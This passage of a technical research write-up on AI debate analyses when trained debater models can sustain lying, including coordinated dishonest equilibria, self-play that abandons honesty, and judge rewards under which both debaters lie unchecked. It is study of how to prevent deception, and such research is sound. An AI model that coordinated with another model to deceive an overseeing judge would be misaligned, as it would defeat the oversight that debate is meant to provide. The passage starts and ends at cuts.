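4. Every entry of A + B is within s/2 of the midpoint of its range. The midpoint itself drops out, because the entries of x − x* add up to zero. The term with A + B is therefore at most (s/2)·‖x − x*‖·‖y − y*‖, where ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. This is at most (s/4)·(‖x − x*‖² + ‖y − y*‖²).
5. Pinsker's inequality states that ‖x − x*‖² ≤ 2·KL(x‖x*). The term is therefore at most (s/2)·(KL(x‖x*) + KL(y‖y*)).

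Combining steps 3 and 5 gives

(β − s/2)·E[KL(x‖x*) + KL(y‖y*)] ≤ total regret.

If β > s/2 and regret is zero, both divergences must be zero, so the regularised equilibrium is the only CCE. The debaters can still gain something from coordination, but they lose more by moving away from x* and y*.

The inequality averages the distance from equilibrium over training steps, so it covers a randomly chosen checkpoint as well as the averaged policies. It doesn't cover the last checkpoint, which could be one of a few that are far from equilibrium. The bound is also weak when β is just above s/2. If each debater has regret of at most ε, the dishonest share can differ from its equilibrium value by up to √(ε/(2β − s)). With β = 0.25, s = 0.4 and ε = 0.001, that is 10 percentage points.

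### How honest the remaining equilibrium is

Without a KL penalty, the framing game with a matching bonus of λ = 0.2 and an honest edge of e = 0.1 has a CCE that is 100% dishonest. The two payoffs add up to 0.4 when the framings match and 0 when they don't, so s = 0.4 and any β above 0.2 leaves a single equilibrium.

With β = 0.25, that equilibrium multiplies the reference model's odds of honesty by exp(0.1/0.25), or about 1.49. If the reference model is honest half the time, its odds of 1 to 1 become 1.49 to 1, and 40% of the debaters' arguments are dishonest. If it is honest 90% of the time, its odds of 9 to 1 become 13.4 to 1, and 7% are dishonest. The penalty removes the coordination, but it also makes the debaters' honesty depend on the reference model's.

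The table shows how the dishonest share changes with β when the reference models choose each framing half the time regardless of honesty. Each cell gives the share in a regularised Nash equilibrium, then the largest share in any CCE of the penalised game.

| β | Reference honest 50% of the time | Reference honest 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% |
| 0.05 | 12%, 82% | 1%, 47% |
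| 0.1 | 27%, 66% | 4%, 27% |
| 0.15 | 34%, 51% | 5%, 15% |
| 0.2 | 38%, 38% | 6%, 6% |
| 0.25 | 40%, 40% | 7%, 7% |

The second number in each cell comes from comparing what coordination earns with what it costs. Suppose both debaters choose framing A with probability 1/2 + t in odd rounds and 1/2 − t in even rounds. Compared with choosing evenly every time, each gains

G = 2λt² − β·KL(1/2 + t ‖ 1/2)

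per round, where the KL divergence is between the two probabilities of choosing A. The debaters can give up as much as G by lying more than they would in the Nash equilibrium and still have no regret. If d* is the dishonest share in the Nash equilibrium, the largest share d satisfies β·KL(d‖d*) = G, with t chosen to make G as large as possible. G cannot be positive once β reaches λ, which equals s/2 here, so in this game the threshold is exact.

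Up to the threshold, a stronger penalty therefore lowers the worst case but increases lying in the Nash equilibrium. Beyond the threshold, it only pulls the debaters closer to the reference model. The penalty is a poor trade when the shared reward is large relative to the honest edge, unless the reference model is already mostly honest. It is a better trade when the shared reward is small. For example, with λ = 0.02 and e = 0.1, up to 10% of arguments can be dishonest without a penalty. With β = 0.025, there is one equilibrium, and only 2% of arguments are dishonest even if the reference model lies half the time.

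A small incentive to deviate is not evidence of honesty here. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for how much a player in a quantal response equilibrium could gain by deviating if there were no penalty. For the equilibrium with 40% dishonesty, the formula gives an average gain of only 0.04, because each debater would gain 0.1 by replacing a lie but lies only 40% of the time.

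A developer could reduce dishonesty further by making the trained policy the new reference model and training again. The condition β > s/2 doesn't involve the reference model, so every stage has a single equilibrium. In the example with β = 0.25, each stage multiplies the odds of honesty by 1.49. After ten stages, a model that was originally honest half the time would lie about 2% of the time. But the penalty would no longer keep the policy close to the original model, and staying close was meant to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the judge.

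### Related conditions for uniqueness

The proof above is a case of a more general criterion by Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*. They prove that an outcome a* is the only CCE if there are positive weights γᵢ such that, for every other outcome a,

Σᵢ γᵢ·[uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(a*ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] < 0.

The criterion requires that whenever play departs from a*, the players' weighted total gain from returning to their own parts of a* is positive. It also covers games with a continuum of actions, so each debater's action can be a whole policy. The proof above shows that the regularised equilibrium meets the criterion with equal weights when β > s/2.

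Hussain and colleagues give conditions under which Q-learning, a rule that favours options with higher estimated payoffs, converges to a unique quantal response equilibrium. For two players, one condition is that β exceeds half the spectral norm of A + B (the most the matrix can stretch a vector). In the framing game with λ = 0.2, this requires β > 0.4, twice the threshold above. The difference grows with the number of texts. If each framing had 1,000 possible texts, this condition would require β > 200, while s would still be 0.4. Their other condition is that β exceeds the largest change in a player's payoff that the opponent can cause. This threshold is 0.3 in the framing game however many texts there are, but unlike the threshold based on A + B, it doesn't fall to zero in a zero-sum game.

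A weaker penalty is enough to make the Nash equilibrium unique. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) describes a result by Rosen, which guarantees a unique Nash equilibrium when the players' combined incentives satisfy a form of strict concavity. Applying Pinsker's inequality to that condition gives β > s/4. In the framing game, any β between 0.1 and 0.2 therefore leaves one Nash equilibrium but many CCEs. *Robust Quantitative Comparative Statics for a Multimarket Paradox* (2013) also notes that some games with a strictly concave potential have several CCEs, although their correlated equilibrium is unique. In debate with shared rewards, proving that the regularised Nash equilibrium is unique therefore doesn't prove that the CCE is unique.

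Recent work on language models includes both kinds of result. *DICE* (2026) uses a condition related to Rosen's to prove that several coordinating language models have a unique entropy-regularised equilibrium. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, study learning from a fixed dataset. Their method for finding a regularised Nash equilibrium assumes access to a procedure that computes one, though they acknowledge that this computation is often intractable. Their practical algorithm is guaranteed to reach only a CCE.

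The effect of a KL penalty also depends on which policy it applies to. Chen and Zhang compute a player's penalty from its average policy across the whole joint distribution, whereas the proof above penalizes the policy used at each training step. Under their definition, debaters who switch framings together receive no penalty for switching if they use each framing equally often overall. In the framing game with β = 0.25 and a reference model that is honest half the time, a CCE can then be 83% dishonest, compared with 40% when the penalty applies at each step.

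### Penalty weights in practice

The threshold is probably higher than the weights developers would want to use. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the equilibrium formula implies that training can make a response at most exp(1/β) times as likely as under the reference model. At β = 0.25, that limit is about 55. If the reference model finds a decisive honest argument once in a million attempts, the trained debater will use it at most 55 times in a million. A weight high enough to rule out coordination can therefore also keep the debaters from learning much that is new.

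*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) uses β = 0.1 when training models by self-play against a language-model judge. Its method, direct preference optimization, learns from pairs of better and worse responses and measures reward in log-odds of being preferred. When both sides are equally likely to win, changing the probability of winning by 0.1 changes the log-odds by about 0.4, so this β corresponds to roughly 0.025 on the scale of the examples above. In the framing game, it would exceed the threshold only for matching bonuses below 0.025. One set of runs in the paper also divides by response length, which makes the effective weight on a 500-token response 500 times smaller. The result gives no protection in projects that have dropped the KL penalty.

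A weak penalty also slows convergence. Sokota and colleagues study magnetic mirror descent, where each step maximises payoff minus two KL penalties, one for moving away from a reference policy (the "magnet") and one for moving away from the current policy. In zero-sum games, the latest policy converges to the regularised equilibrium. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, their bound on the distance to that equilibrium halves about every 70 steps at β = 0.1 and about every 6,900 steps at β = 0.01. The proof assumes incentives like those of a zero-sum game, so it does not extend directly to debates with shared rewards.

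The proof also assumes that Alice can move to x* while Bob's policy stays the same, which may not be possible when one network plays both debaters. Kenton and colleagues train a single model in both roles, with different prompts. For each training question, they pick one turn of the debate at random, sample several alternatives for it and calculate the gradient from only those responses, treating the earlier turns as fixed. This gives each role credit for its own choices, as the definition of regret requires. But every update combines gradients from both roles and changes their shared weights, and Kenton and colleagues warn that the roles may interfere with each other's learning. If the network cannot represent x* in one role without changing its behaviour in the other, training may stop improving while a debater still has regret against x*. The bound then allows the policies to stay far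 from the regularised equilibrium, even with β above s/2. Separate networks would avoid this but need twice the memory.

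## Which of these outcomes real learning algorithms reach

The two debaters who lie forever in the framing game have no regret, but only because their learning rule specifies that they lie. Common learning algorithms allow fewer outcomes. If every lie has an honest counterpart that beats it whatever the opponent does, debaters trained with most of these algorithms stop lying. If honesty has a weaker advantage, debaters trained with some of them can stop being honest, even in a game whose only Nash equilibrium is honest.

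### How Hedge drops a dominated lie

Suppose a lie earns at least e less than its honest counterpart in every round. After t rounds its total is at least e·t lower. Since Hedge weights each strategy by exp(η × total payoff), the probability of the lie divided by that of its honest counterpart is at most

(starting ratio) × exp(−η·e·t).

With η = 0.05, e = 0.1 and t = 1,000, the ratio falls to exp(−5), or about 0.7%, of its starting value. It falls in every round, whatever the opponent does. In the framing game, a Hedge debater who starts honest half the time tells about 139 lies on average, however long the run lasts. Hedge therefore never reaches the CCE in which both debaters always lie.

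A bad starting point delays this only slightly. If the lie starts out 500,000 times as likely as its honest counterpart, the two become equally likely after about 2,600 rounds. *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (2022) cites a 2017 paper for the proof that Hedge eliminates dominated strategies in finite time.

Whether learning eliminates a dominated lie can depend on the exact form of the update. Some versions of multiplicative weights multiply each strategy's weight by 1 + η × payoff instead of exp(η × payoff). These still remove a lie that a single honest argument always beats, but *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies* (Viossat, 2018) shows that updates of this kind can keep a strategy that is dominated only by a mixture of others. Suppose two honest arguments earn 0.9 and 0.1, trading places every round, while a lie always earns 0.45. Picking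 an honest argument at random earns 0.5 on average, so this mixture dominates the lie. With η = 1, however, the lie's weight grows by a factor of 1.45 per round, while each honest argument's weight grows by an average factor of only √(1.9 × 1.1), or about 1.446, so the lie eventually holds nearly all the weight. With η = 0.5, the factors are 1.225 for the lie and about 1.234 for the honest arguments, so the lie's share shrinks toward zero. Using small steps avoids the problem, as does using Hedge, the exponential version of the update.

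### Regret matching and mean-based learners

Regret matching plays only strategies with positive regret, each with probability proportional to its regret. A strategy's regret is how much more the player would have earned so far by always using it. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that a class of rules like this one eventually drops strictly dominated strategies. If a debater's largest regret is ε, every strategy with positive regret earns within ε of the best reply's payoff against the opponent's average play. A lie always earns at least e less than its honest counterpart, so once ε is below e, no lie has positive regret and the debater stops lying.

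The alternating liars in the framing game avoid this because they have almost no positive regret, and low regret alone does not determine what such a player does. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk assume that a player without positive regret repeats one fixed strategy. If that strategy is a lie, the player soon regrets not having used its honest counterpart. From then on, the player's largest regret stays above zero, and the argument above applies.

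*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies mean-based learners, a class that includes Hedge. Over T rounds, such a learner plays a strategy with probability at most γ once that strategy's total payoff is more than γT behind another's, where γ approaches zero as T grows. A dominated lie, which earns at least e less than some other strategy in every round, falls that far behind after at most γT/e rounds. With γ = 0.001 and e = 0.1, that is the first 1% of the run, and afterwards the debater uses the lie at most once in a thousand rounds on average.

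Kolumbus and Nisan also prove that if the average joint play of two mean-based learners settles on a single distribution, that distribution is a "co-undominated" CCE. In such a CCE, neither player uses a strategy that is weakly dominated against the strategies the opponent actually uses. A strategy is weakly dominated if another never does worse and sometimes does better. A mean-based learner would drop such a strategy because it would keep falling behind the better one. The result does not cover runs in which average play never settles.

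This protection also depends on what the opponent does. If Bob never raises the objection that exposes a certain lie, the lie may earn as much as the truth, and a co-undominated CCE can contain it. Kolumbus and Nisan found a similar problem in second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the other bidder's bid, and bidding one's true value is weakly dominant. They simulated two multiplicative-weights learners who valued the item at 1 and 0.5. The first soon won almost every auction, so the second earned nothing whatever it bid and never learned to bid its true value. The winner paid about 0.27 on average, instead of the 0.5 it would have paid if the second had bid truthfully. Likewise, if Bob loses a debate to an honest Alice whatever he does, he has no incentive to stay honest.

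In their simulations of an auction for two advertising slots, two multiplicative-weights learners with equal values kept changing their bids but bid nearly the same amount in each round, whereas in the Nash equilibrium they would bid independently. The auctioneer received 31% of the total value, compared with 33% in the Nash equilibrium. Even without a mediator, ordinary algorithms like these can therefore produce the correlation that a dishonest CCE requires, even if they filter out strictly dominated lies.

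### Lies that become dominated one after another

Some lies become dominated only after the opponent has given up certain strategies. For example, a vague false claim may do better than the truth as long as Bob sometimes concedes, but worse once he stops. Removing dominated strategies step by step is called iterated elimination.

*Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination* (Wu, Xu and Yao, 2021) constructs games in which a broad family of no-regret algorithms needs exponentially many rounds to remove every strategy that iterated elimination of dominated strategies would remove. Each player sees only a noisy payoff for the strategy it played. Algorithms with low swap regret can be just as slow.

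These algorithms can be slow because they give old rewards as much weight as new ones. Suppose a lie earns 0.1 more than the truth for 1,000 rounds and 0.1 less after that. Its total payoff stays ahead for another 1,000 rounds. If the next lie in the chain starts earning less than the truth only when this lie's total payoff is no longer ahead, the delay doubles again, and ten doublings turn 1,000 rounds into about a million. Wu and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that gradually discounts old rewards. If all players use it, they need only polynomially many rounds.

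### A game in which self-play abandons honesty

When no single lie is dominated, standard learning can eliminate honesty. *Evolutionary dynamics may eliminate all strategies used in correlated equilibrium* (Viossat, 2009) gives a game with four strategies, which we can interpret as honesty and three dishonest styles of argument. Each dishonest style beats one of the other two and loses to the other, as in rock-paper-scissors. A winning style earns ε and a losing one −1, while honesty earns (−1 + ε)/3 + α against any dishonest style. The table shows a debater's own payoffs for ε = 0.5 and α = 0.1.

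| | Opponent uses style 1 | Style 2 | Style 3 | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Style 1** | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| **Style 2** | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −0.1 |
| **Style 3** | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.1 |
| **Honest** | −0.067 | −0.067 | −0.067 | 0 |

Honesty earns exactly 0.1 more than picking a dishonest style at random, whatever the opponent does. But it does not dominate any single dishonest style, because each one earns more than honesty against the style it beats.

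The only correlated equilibrium is for both debaters to be honest. To check this, consider two ways in which a debater could replace its dishonest arguments. It could always be honest instead, or it could switch to the style that beats the one it was about to use. Add up both debaters' gains, giving the second replacement a weight of 0.3:

| Outcome | Gain from honesty | Gain from the style that beats one's own | Weighted total |
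|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the same style | −0.133 | 1 | 0.167 |
| They use different styles | 0.367 | −0.5 | 0.217 |
| Only one is honest | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Both honest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a correlated equilibrium, no replacement gains anything on average, so the weighted total cannot be positive on average. Every outcome with any dishonesty has a positive total, so none can occur. Honesty is therefore the only correlated equilibrium, and so also the only Nash equilibrium.

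A CCE can still be entirely dishonest. Suppose both debaters always use the same style, chosen from styles 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability. They draw every time and earn 0, so neither would gain by committing to honesty, which earns −0.067, or to one style, which earns −0.167.

Self-play can lead to an outcome of this kind. Viossat studies the replicator dynamics, the limit of Hedge as η approaches zero, in which each strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. He proves that honesty disappears from an open set of starting points, meaning that small changes to these starting points do not save it. With the payoffs above, this happens as follows:

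1. Suppose the policy uses style 1 almost all the time. Its two copies usually draw and earn about 0. Honesty earns −0.067 against style 1, so its share shrinks by about 6.7% per unit of time.
2. Style 2 earns 0.5 against style 1, so it grows and takes over. Style 3 then replaces style 2, style 1 replaces style 3, and the cycle repeats.
3. Each style stays in control about twice as long as the one before. While style 1 is in control, style 3 shrinks at a rate of 1. When style 2 takes over, style 3 grows back at a rate of only 0.5, so its recovery takes twice as long as its decline.
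4. Honesty recovers somewhat during each switch, because dishonest arguments then often lose to each other and lower the average payoff. Adding up this effect over a whole switch shows that it doubles honesty's share.
5. The doubling happens once per switch, but the shrinking continues for as long as a style is in control. Honesty therefore loses ground overall once each style lasts longer than about 10 units of time.

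For example, suppose honesty starts with a 1% share and successive styles last 10, 20, 40 and 80 units. Honesty's share after each style is then about 1%, 0.5%, 0.08% and 0.0007%.

The mixture of all three styles disappears, as expected of a dominated strategy, because at any moment at least one of the styles is very rare. This does not make the policy more honest, because it can still use the styles one at a time.

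The outcome depends on the starting point. If the policy is honest more than 40% of the time at the start, honesty always wins. If honesty's share is h and all other arguments use one style, honesty earns −0.067(1 − h) and the style earns −0.1h, so honesty earns more when h > 0.4. If the dishonest arguments use several styles, honesty does even better by comparison. Honesty also wins if the three styles are equally common at the start, as in a policy that chooses among all four strategies at random.

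### Why losses have to cost more than wins earn

Two debaters using different dishonest styles earn 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 in total, but two using the same style earn 0, which rewards them for using the same style. The payoffs are in the same proportions as in the earlier reward scheme, where a win earns 1, a loss −2 and a draw 0.

If a win instead adds as much as a loss subtracts (ε = 1), the effect disappears. The policy then earns 0 on average whatever mix of styles it uses, while honesty earns α = 0.1 against every dishonest style, so honesty's share grows whenever it starts above zero. For any ε below 1, Viossat's condition for the game is that α is less than (1 − ε)/3, so honesty needs a smaller advantage to survive when wins and losses are closer in size.

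Viossat shows that the effect persists under small changes to the payoffs and also occurs under several other learning dynamics, including one in which the policy moves steadily toward its best reply. With suitable payoffs, the set of starting points from which honesty wins can be arbitrarily small.

### What carries over to debate training

Viossat's model fits self-play best when one policy argues both sides and the sides have the same role. The policy's two copies then always have the same probabilities, so they change style together.

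With two separate learners, the result holds if they start with identical policies, because the policies then stay identical. Viossat does not prove it for learners that start out slightly different, and there is reason to expect honesty to do better in that case. If the learners drift apart until one uses style 2 while the other still uses style 1, the learner using style 1 earns −1 per round and would earn much more by being honest.

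Debaters can also differ by role. One may speak first, or one may propose an answer and the other criticise it. A model that plays both roles under different prompts, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, can behave differently in each. It then resembles two learners that share weights, and Viossat's result does not cover this case.

Training also takes finite steps, while Viossat's proof covers only continuous time. The pattern should still appear in Hedge, because when one style is dominant, a single step of Hedge with step size η changes the odds of any other strategy by the same proportion as the replicator dynamics do over η units of time. At η = 0.05, the 150 units in the example take 3,000 rounds.

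Real training also learns from sampled arguments instead of exact average payoffs. If a style's probability falls below one in a million, training may never sample it again. The policy could then keep using one dishonest style, even though the style that beats it would earn more. A KL penalty counteracts this by pulling rare arguments back toward their frequency in the reference model.

Other algorithms may also reach outcomes that are not Nash equilibria. *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated* proves that in two-player games this algorithm reaches either a Nash equilibrium or a strong CCE. A CCE is strong if every fixed strategy does strictly worse than following it, which is true of the CCE in which both debaters always use the same dishonest style.

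### Learning without swap regret

Low swap regret would rule out both kinds of dishonesty. If every lie has an honest counterpart that earns at least 0.1 more, a swap regret of 0.01 limits lies to 10% of arguments. In Viossat's game, the weighted totals above imply that the dishonest share is at most 15.6 times the debaters' swap regret, or about 16% when swap regret is 0.01.

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes another advantage of low swap regret. An opponent that plans over many rounds can sometimes exploit a learner with low external regret, earning more than it would by committing to one strategy and letting the learner best-respond. Low swap regret prevents this, which could matter in debate if one debater learned to influence how the other trains.

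A standard method turns any learner with low external regret into one with low swap regret. It runs a copy of the learner for each strategy to learn what to play instead of that strategy. The debater then plays a mixture that stays the same when these replacements are applied. According to *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning for Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player General-Sum Games* (2021), all known methods at the time had to calculate such a mixture in every round. A debater with 2^1000 possible texts cannot even list its strategies.

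Chen and colleagues avoid listing all N texts by assuming access to an oracle, a procedure that searches for good replies. They use a "smooth" oracle, which adds random noise to the payoffs before it searches, because with an oracle that only finds the best reply to past play, regret still grows with √N in the worst case. In each round, their algorithm queries the smooth oracle many times for the most profitable replacement of past arguments, averages the answers and finds a mixture of arguments that the average replacement leaves almost unchanged. Over T rounds, total internal and external regret are each at most about √(T ln N).

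The computation in each round depends on the number of rounds but not on the number of texts. In their theorem, the algorithm makes T·log(T/δ) oracle queries per round, where T is the number of rounds and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With δ = 0.01 and the 3.5 million rounds calculated earlier for a regret of 0.01, that is still about 70 million queries in every round. Hazan (2023), one of the algorithm's designers, called it "not yet practical" in the talk *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*.

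Chen and colleagues also tested whether noise helps actual debates. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 reading-comprehension questions, and only the debaters could see the passage. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one for up to five rounds. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, and the debaters were shown these probabilities as their rewards.

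In the control condition, the models always chose their most likely next word. The other three conditions added noise to the rewards the debaters saw, randomness to their choice of words, or both. Adding both raised the share of correct verdicts the most, with p = 0.045 in a one-tailed test. This is weak evidence because the experiment compared three conditions with the control. Nobody trained the debaters or measured their regret, and the game was zero-sum, so the experiment does not show whether the algorithm would prevent dishonesty under shared rewards.

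### Assuming that good arguments stand out

The oracle algorithm keeps internal regret low, but not necessarily swap regret. Buzaglo and colleagues achieve low swap regret by assuming a "hidden game", in which an unknown set of r of the N texts is good and every text in that set earns more than every text outside the set, whatever the opponent does.

The basic algorithm starts with one text and repeatedly adds the best replies to what it has played so far. Only good texts can be best replies, so every text it adds after the first is good. It then minimises swap regret within this small set. The full algorithm keeps total swap regret to about √(T·r³·log r), which does not depend on N, and has low external regret even if there is no hidden game. It also needs a smooth oracle.

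How useful this is for honesty depends on which texts count as good. Buzaglo and colleagues suggest counting arguments that are grammatical and relevant. Many lies are both, so r could still be very large. Ignoring constant factors, reaching an average swap regret of 0.01 takes about 23 million rounds when r = 10 and about 70 trillion when r = 1,000.

If only honest arguments counted as good, r might be smaller, but the result would mostly follow from assuming that every honest argument, even a badly written or irrelevant one, does better than every lie against any opponent. Every lie would then be strictly dominated, and Hedge would already drop it. The algorithm would still help with the size of the game, but only in debates where honesty had a clear advantage to begin with.

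### A protocol that makes honesty dominant

Changing the debate may be easier than changing the learning algorithm. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* presents a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims and states whether each is true. Bob checks whether the main claim depends too heavily on a few of them. If it does, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities that the protocol specifies, and Alice breaks that one down. After d levels, the judge checks the remaining claim.

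For example, suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and Alice lists two thirds of them as supporting it. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so she must be wrong about at least one sixth of all papers. If Bob picks a paper at random from her list, he finds an error with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4.

More generally, if the protocol caps each step's sensitivity at ρ (4 in this example), a false answer loses with probability at least ρ^(−d), where d is the number of levels. With three levels, that is 1/64, so playing 300 times and rejecting the answer if Alice ever loses would catch a false answer about 99% of the time. An honest Alice always wins if the question can be broken down in a sufficiently stable way and she can answer each part.

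Whether Bob is a trained model affects learning. His choices follow a formula, so a developer could let a program make them. With such a program, a true answer in the three-level example earns at least 1/64 more than any false one, so false answers are strictly dominated. Hedge with η = 0.05 would reduce the odds of a false answer to 0.7% of their starting value in 6,400 rounds. The example also meets the condition of the certificate described earlier, that a single honest policy beats every lie, so any no-regret learner would have to give up false answers. An average external regret of 0.001 would limit them to 6.4% of answers.

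If Bob is also learning, he may choose claims badly, and a false answer can then do as well as a true one. Honesty is still dominant, but only weakly, and standard learners can fail to reach a weakly dominant strategy, as in the second-price auction. Bob also has little incentive to check carefully when Alice is usually honest, because he then loses most debates either way. A shared reward would create a further problem if it could raise the payoff from a false answer by more than the 1/64 lost by giving one.

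*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* states that training for dominant-strategy equilibria is much more stable and tractable in practice than training for the weaker equilibrium of the earlier prover-estimator protocol. This is plausible because the best policy no longer depends on the opponent's, but the paper's proofs cover the protocol's equilibrium and cost, not any learning algorithm.

### Whether policy gradients have low regret

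Developers usually train language models with policy gradients, which make sampled responses more likely if they receive above-average reward. There appears to be no proof that this training has low external regret against a changing opponent, and so none that it has low swap regret. Hazan said that none of the algorithms in his textbook on regret minimisation are useful for a game as large as debate. Chen and colleagues mention a weaker measure, local regret, that suits gradient methods, but consider it less suitable for games in which players choose among separate texts.

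Policy gradients also lack the property that makes Hedge drop dominated lies. Suppose a model has an adjustable score for each argument and chooses an argument with probability proportional to exp(score). An ordinary policy-gradient step changes each score by an amount proportional to

(probability of the argument) × (its payoff − the average payoff).

Suppose a lie has probability 0.2 and earns 0.6, its honest counterpart has probability 0.01 and earns 0.7, and all other arguments earn 0.4. The average payoff is 0.443. The lie's score rises in proportion to 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.443) = 0.031, and the honest argument's score rises in proportion to 0.01 × (0.7 − 0.443) = 0.003. The lie becomes more likely relative to its honest counterpart, even though it earns less. Hedge would make the honest argument more likely relative to the lie, because its update does not depend on how likely an argument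 already is.

The honest argument can still catch up, because as the lie becomes common, the average payoff approaches 0.6 and the lie gains less from each step. But the opponent may change in the meantime, so the guarantee for Hedge does not carry over. In a real model, arguments also share parameters, so training on one changes the probabilities of others, which could speed up or slow down the move to honesty.

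To test a debater for swap regret, a developer with a frozen judge could take debates from several stages of training, replace false statements with honest counterparts, let the same version of the opponent respond, and have the judge score the original and edited debates. If the edited debates score higher on average, the debater has swap regret. Otherwise, it may still have swap regret from replacements the developer did not try.

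## When the judge is trained as well

In the earlier games, the judge followed a fixed rule, so a lie that did worse than its honest counterpart at one point in training did worse throughout training. If the developer also trains the judge, the same lie can win at one point in training and lose at another. With the judge as a third player, debaters can be dishonest almost all the time even when none of the three has any swap regret.

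### Why the zero-sum theorem does not extend to three players

If the debaters earn a reward only for winning, their payoffs still sum to zero whatever rule the judge uses. But the proof of the zero-sum theorem fails when the judge is trained as well.

That proof combines two comparisons, which show that neither Alice nor Bob gains by committing to a fixed strategy against the other's average play. With a trained judge, each debater's comparison depends on which of the opponent's arguments coincided with which of the judge's rules. The proof can combine the two comparisons only if the judge's rule is independent of both debaters' arguments, as it is when the judge is frozen.

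Choosing the judge's reward so that the three payoffs sum to a constant would not be enough. Any two-player general-sum game becomes a three-player constant-sum game if we add a player who does nothing and receives whatever balances the total. The first two players have the same incentives as before, and so the same coarse correlated equilibria.

### One game with three judge rewards

How much dishonesty can survive depends on the judge's reward. The following game, constructed here with invented numbers, shows how.

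Each debater chooses to argue honestly, lie in framing A or lie in framing B. The judge has time to check only one framing per round. A lie scores 1 if the judge misses it and −2 if the judge catches it, and honesty scores 0. Each debater's payoff is its own score minus its opponent's. A debater cannot affect its opponent's score, so it tries to raise its own.

If the judge checks A with probability q, a lie in A scores 1 − 3q on average and a lie in B scores 3q − 2. Both are negative when q is between 1/3 and 2/3. A judge that checks each framing more than a third of the time, independently of what the debaters do, therefore makes honesty the best strategy. Whether it learns to do so depends on its reward:

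| Judge's reward | Nash equilibria | Largest dishonest share in a CCE |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One point per lie caught | All honest | 0% |
| 2. One point if exactly one debater lies and the judge catches it | Some dishonest | 100% |
| 3. Reward 2 plus 0.05 per lie caught | All honest | 98% |

### A point for every lie caught

Under reward 1, every CCE is honest. In a CCE, let C be the average number of lies per round that the judge catches and M the average number it misses, counting both debaters' lies.

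1. Neither debater would gain by always being honest, so each has an average score of at least 0. Adding the two scores gives M − 2C ≥ 0.
2. A judge that picked a framing by tossing a coin would catch half of all lies, or (C + M)/2. The coin is an average of two fixed strategies, so it cannot beat what the judge earns in a CCE. Therefore C ≥ (C + M)/2, which simplifies to C ≥ M.
3. Together, these give M ≥ 2C ≥ 2M, which is possible only if both are zero.

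The argument works because the penalty for a caught lie is larger than the reward for a missed one. If both were 1, two debaters could lie every round in a randomly chosen framing, and the judge could catch at most half of the lies. Lying would then score 0 on average, the same as honesty.

If all three players have average regret of at most ε instead of zero, the same steps show that the dishonest share is at most 5ε, which is 5% when ε = 0.01.

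Reward 1 works because it sets the judge against each debater. Suppose the judge instead earned 2 for each caught lie and lost 1 for each missed one, so that its reward was exactly minus the debaters' total score. That reward equals three times reward 1, minus the number of lies told. The judge can't affect the number of lies, so its incentives are the same under both rewards. In effect, the judge plays a separate zero-sum game against each debater. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* extends the theorem about CCEs to games with more than two players that split into two-player games in this way, provided the players' total reward is constant.

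This reward is also fairly easy to provide, because the developer only has to confirm the lies the judge points out, not find the ones it misses. But once the debaters are honest, the judge gets no reward whichever framing it checks, so it has no incentive to keep checking both. If it drifts towards checking only A, lying in B becomes profitable again. Low regret keeps such episodes rare on average but does not prevent them.

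### A point only for a single liar

Reward 2 resembles training a judge to name the honest debater. When both debaters lie, no verdict is right, so the judge earns nothing.

Suppose both debaters always lie in B and the judge always checks A. Each debater scores 1, so each has a payoff of 0. A debater that switched to honesty would get 0 − 1 = −1, and one that switched to lying in A would get −2 − 1 = −3. The judge earns 0, and would still earn 0 if it checked B, because both debaters are lying. No player can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium in which every argument is a lie. Each debater's lie removes the judge's incentive to expose the other's, even if the debaters have no agreement.

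### A small bonus that fixes only the Nash equilibria

Reward 3 adds 0.05 for each caught lie. In the equilibrium just described, the judge would now earn 0.1 by checking B, so that equilibrium disappears. In fact, every Nash equilibrium is now honest. In a Nash equilibrium the judge checks A with some probability q, independently of the debaters, which leaves these cases:

- If q is below 1/3, lying in A scores more than honesty or lying in B, so both debaters lie in A. The judge would then earn 0.1 by checking A and nothing by checking B, so it would always check A. That contradicts q being below 1/3.
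- If q is exactly 1/3, a lie in A scores the same as honesty and a lie in B scores less. Any lies are therefore in A, and the judge would again always check A, so there can be no lies.
- If q is between 1/3 and 2/3, every lie scores less than honesty.
- If q is 2/3 or more, the first two arguments apply with A and B exchanged.

Now consider this joint distribution:

| What happens | Share of rounds | Judge earns | Alice earns |
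|---|---|---|---|
| Both lie in A, judge checks B | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| Both lie in B, judge checks A | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| Only Alice lies, and the judge catches her | 5% | 1.05 | −2 |
| Only Bob lies, and the judge catches him | 5% | 1.05 | 2 |

In each of the last two rows, the lie is in A half the time. Both debaters lie in 90% of rounds and one of them lies in the other 10%, so the dishonest share is 95%.

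To confirm that this is a CCE, compare what each player earns with what it would earn from each fixed strategy:

| Player | Follows the distribution | Fixed strategies |
|---|---|---|
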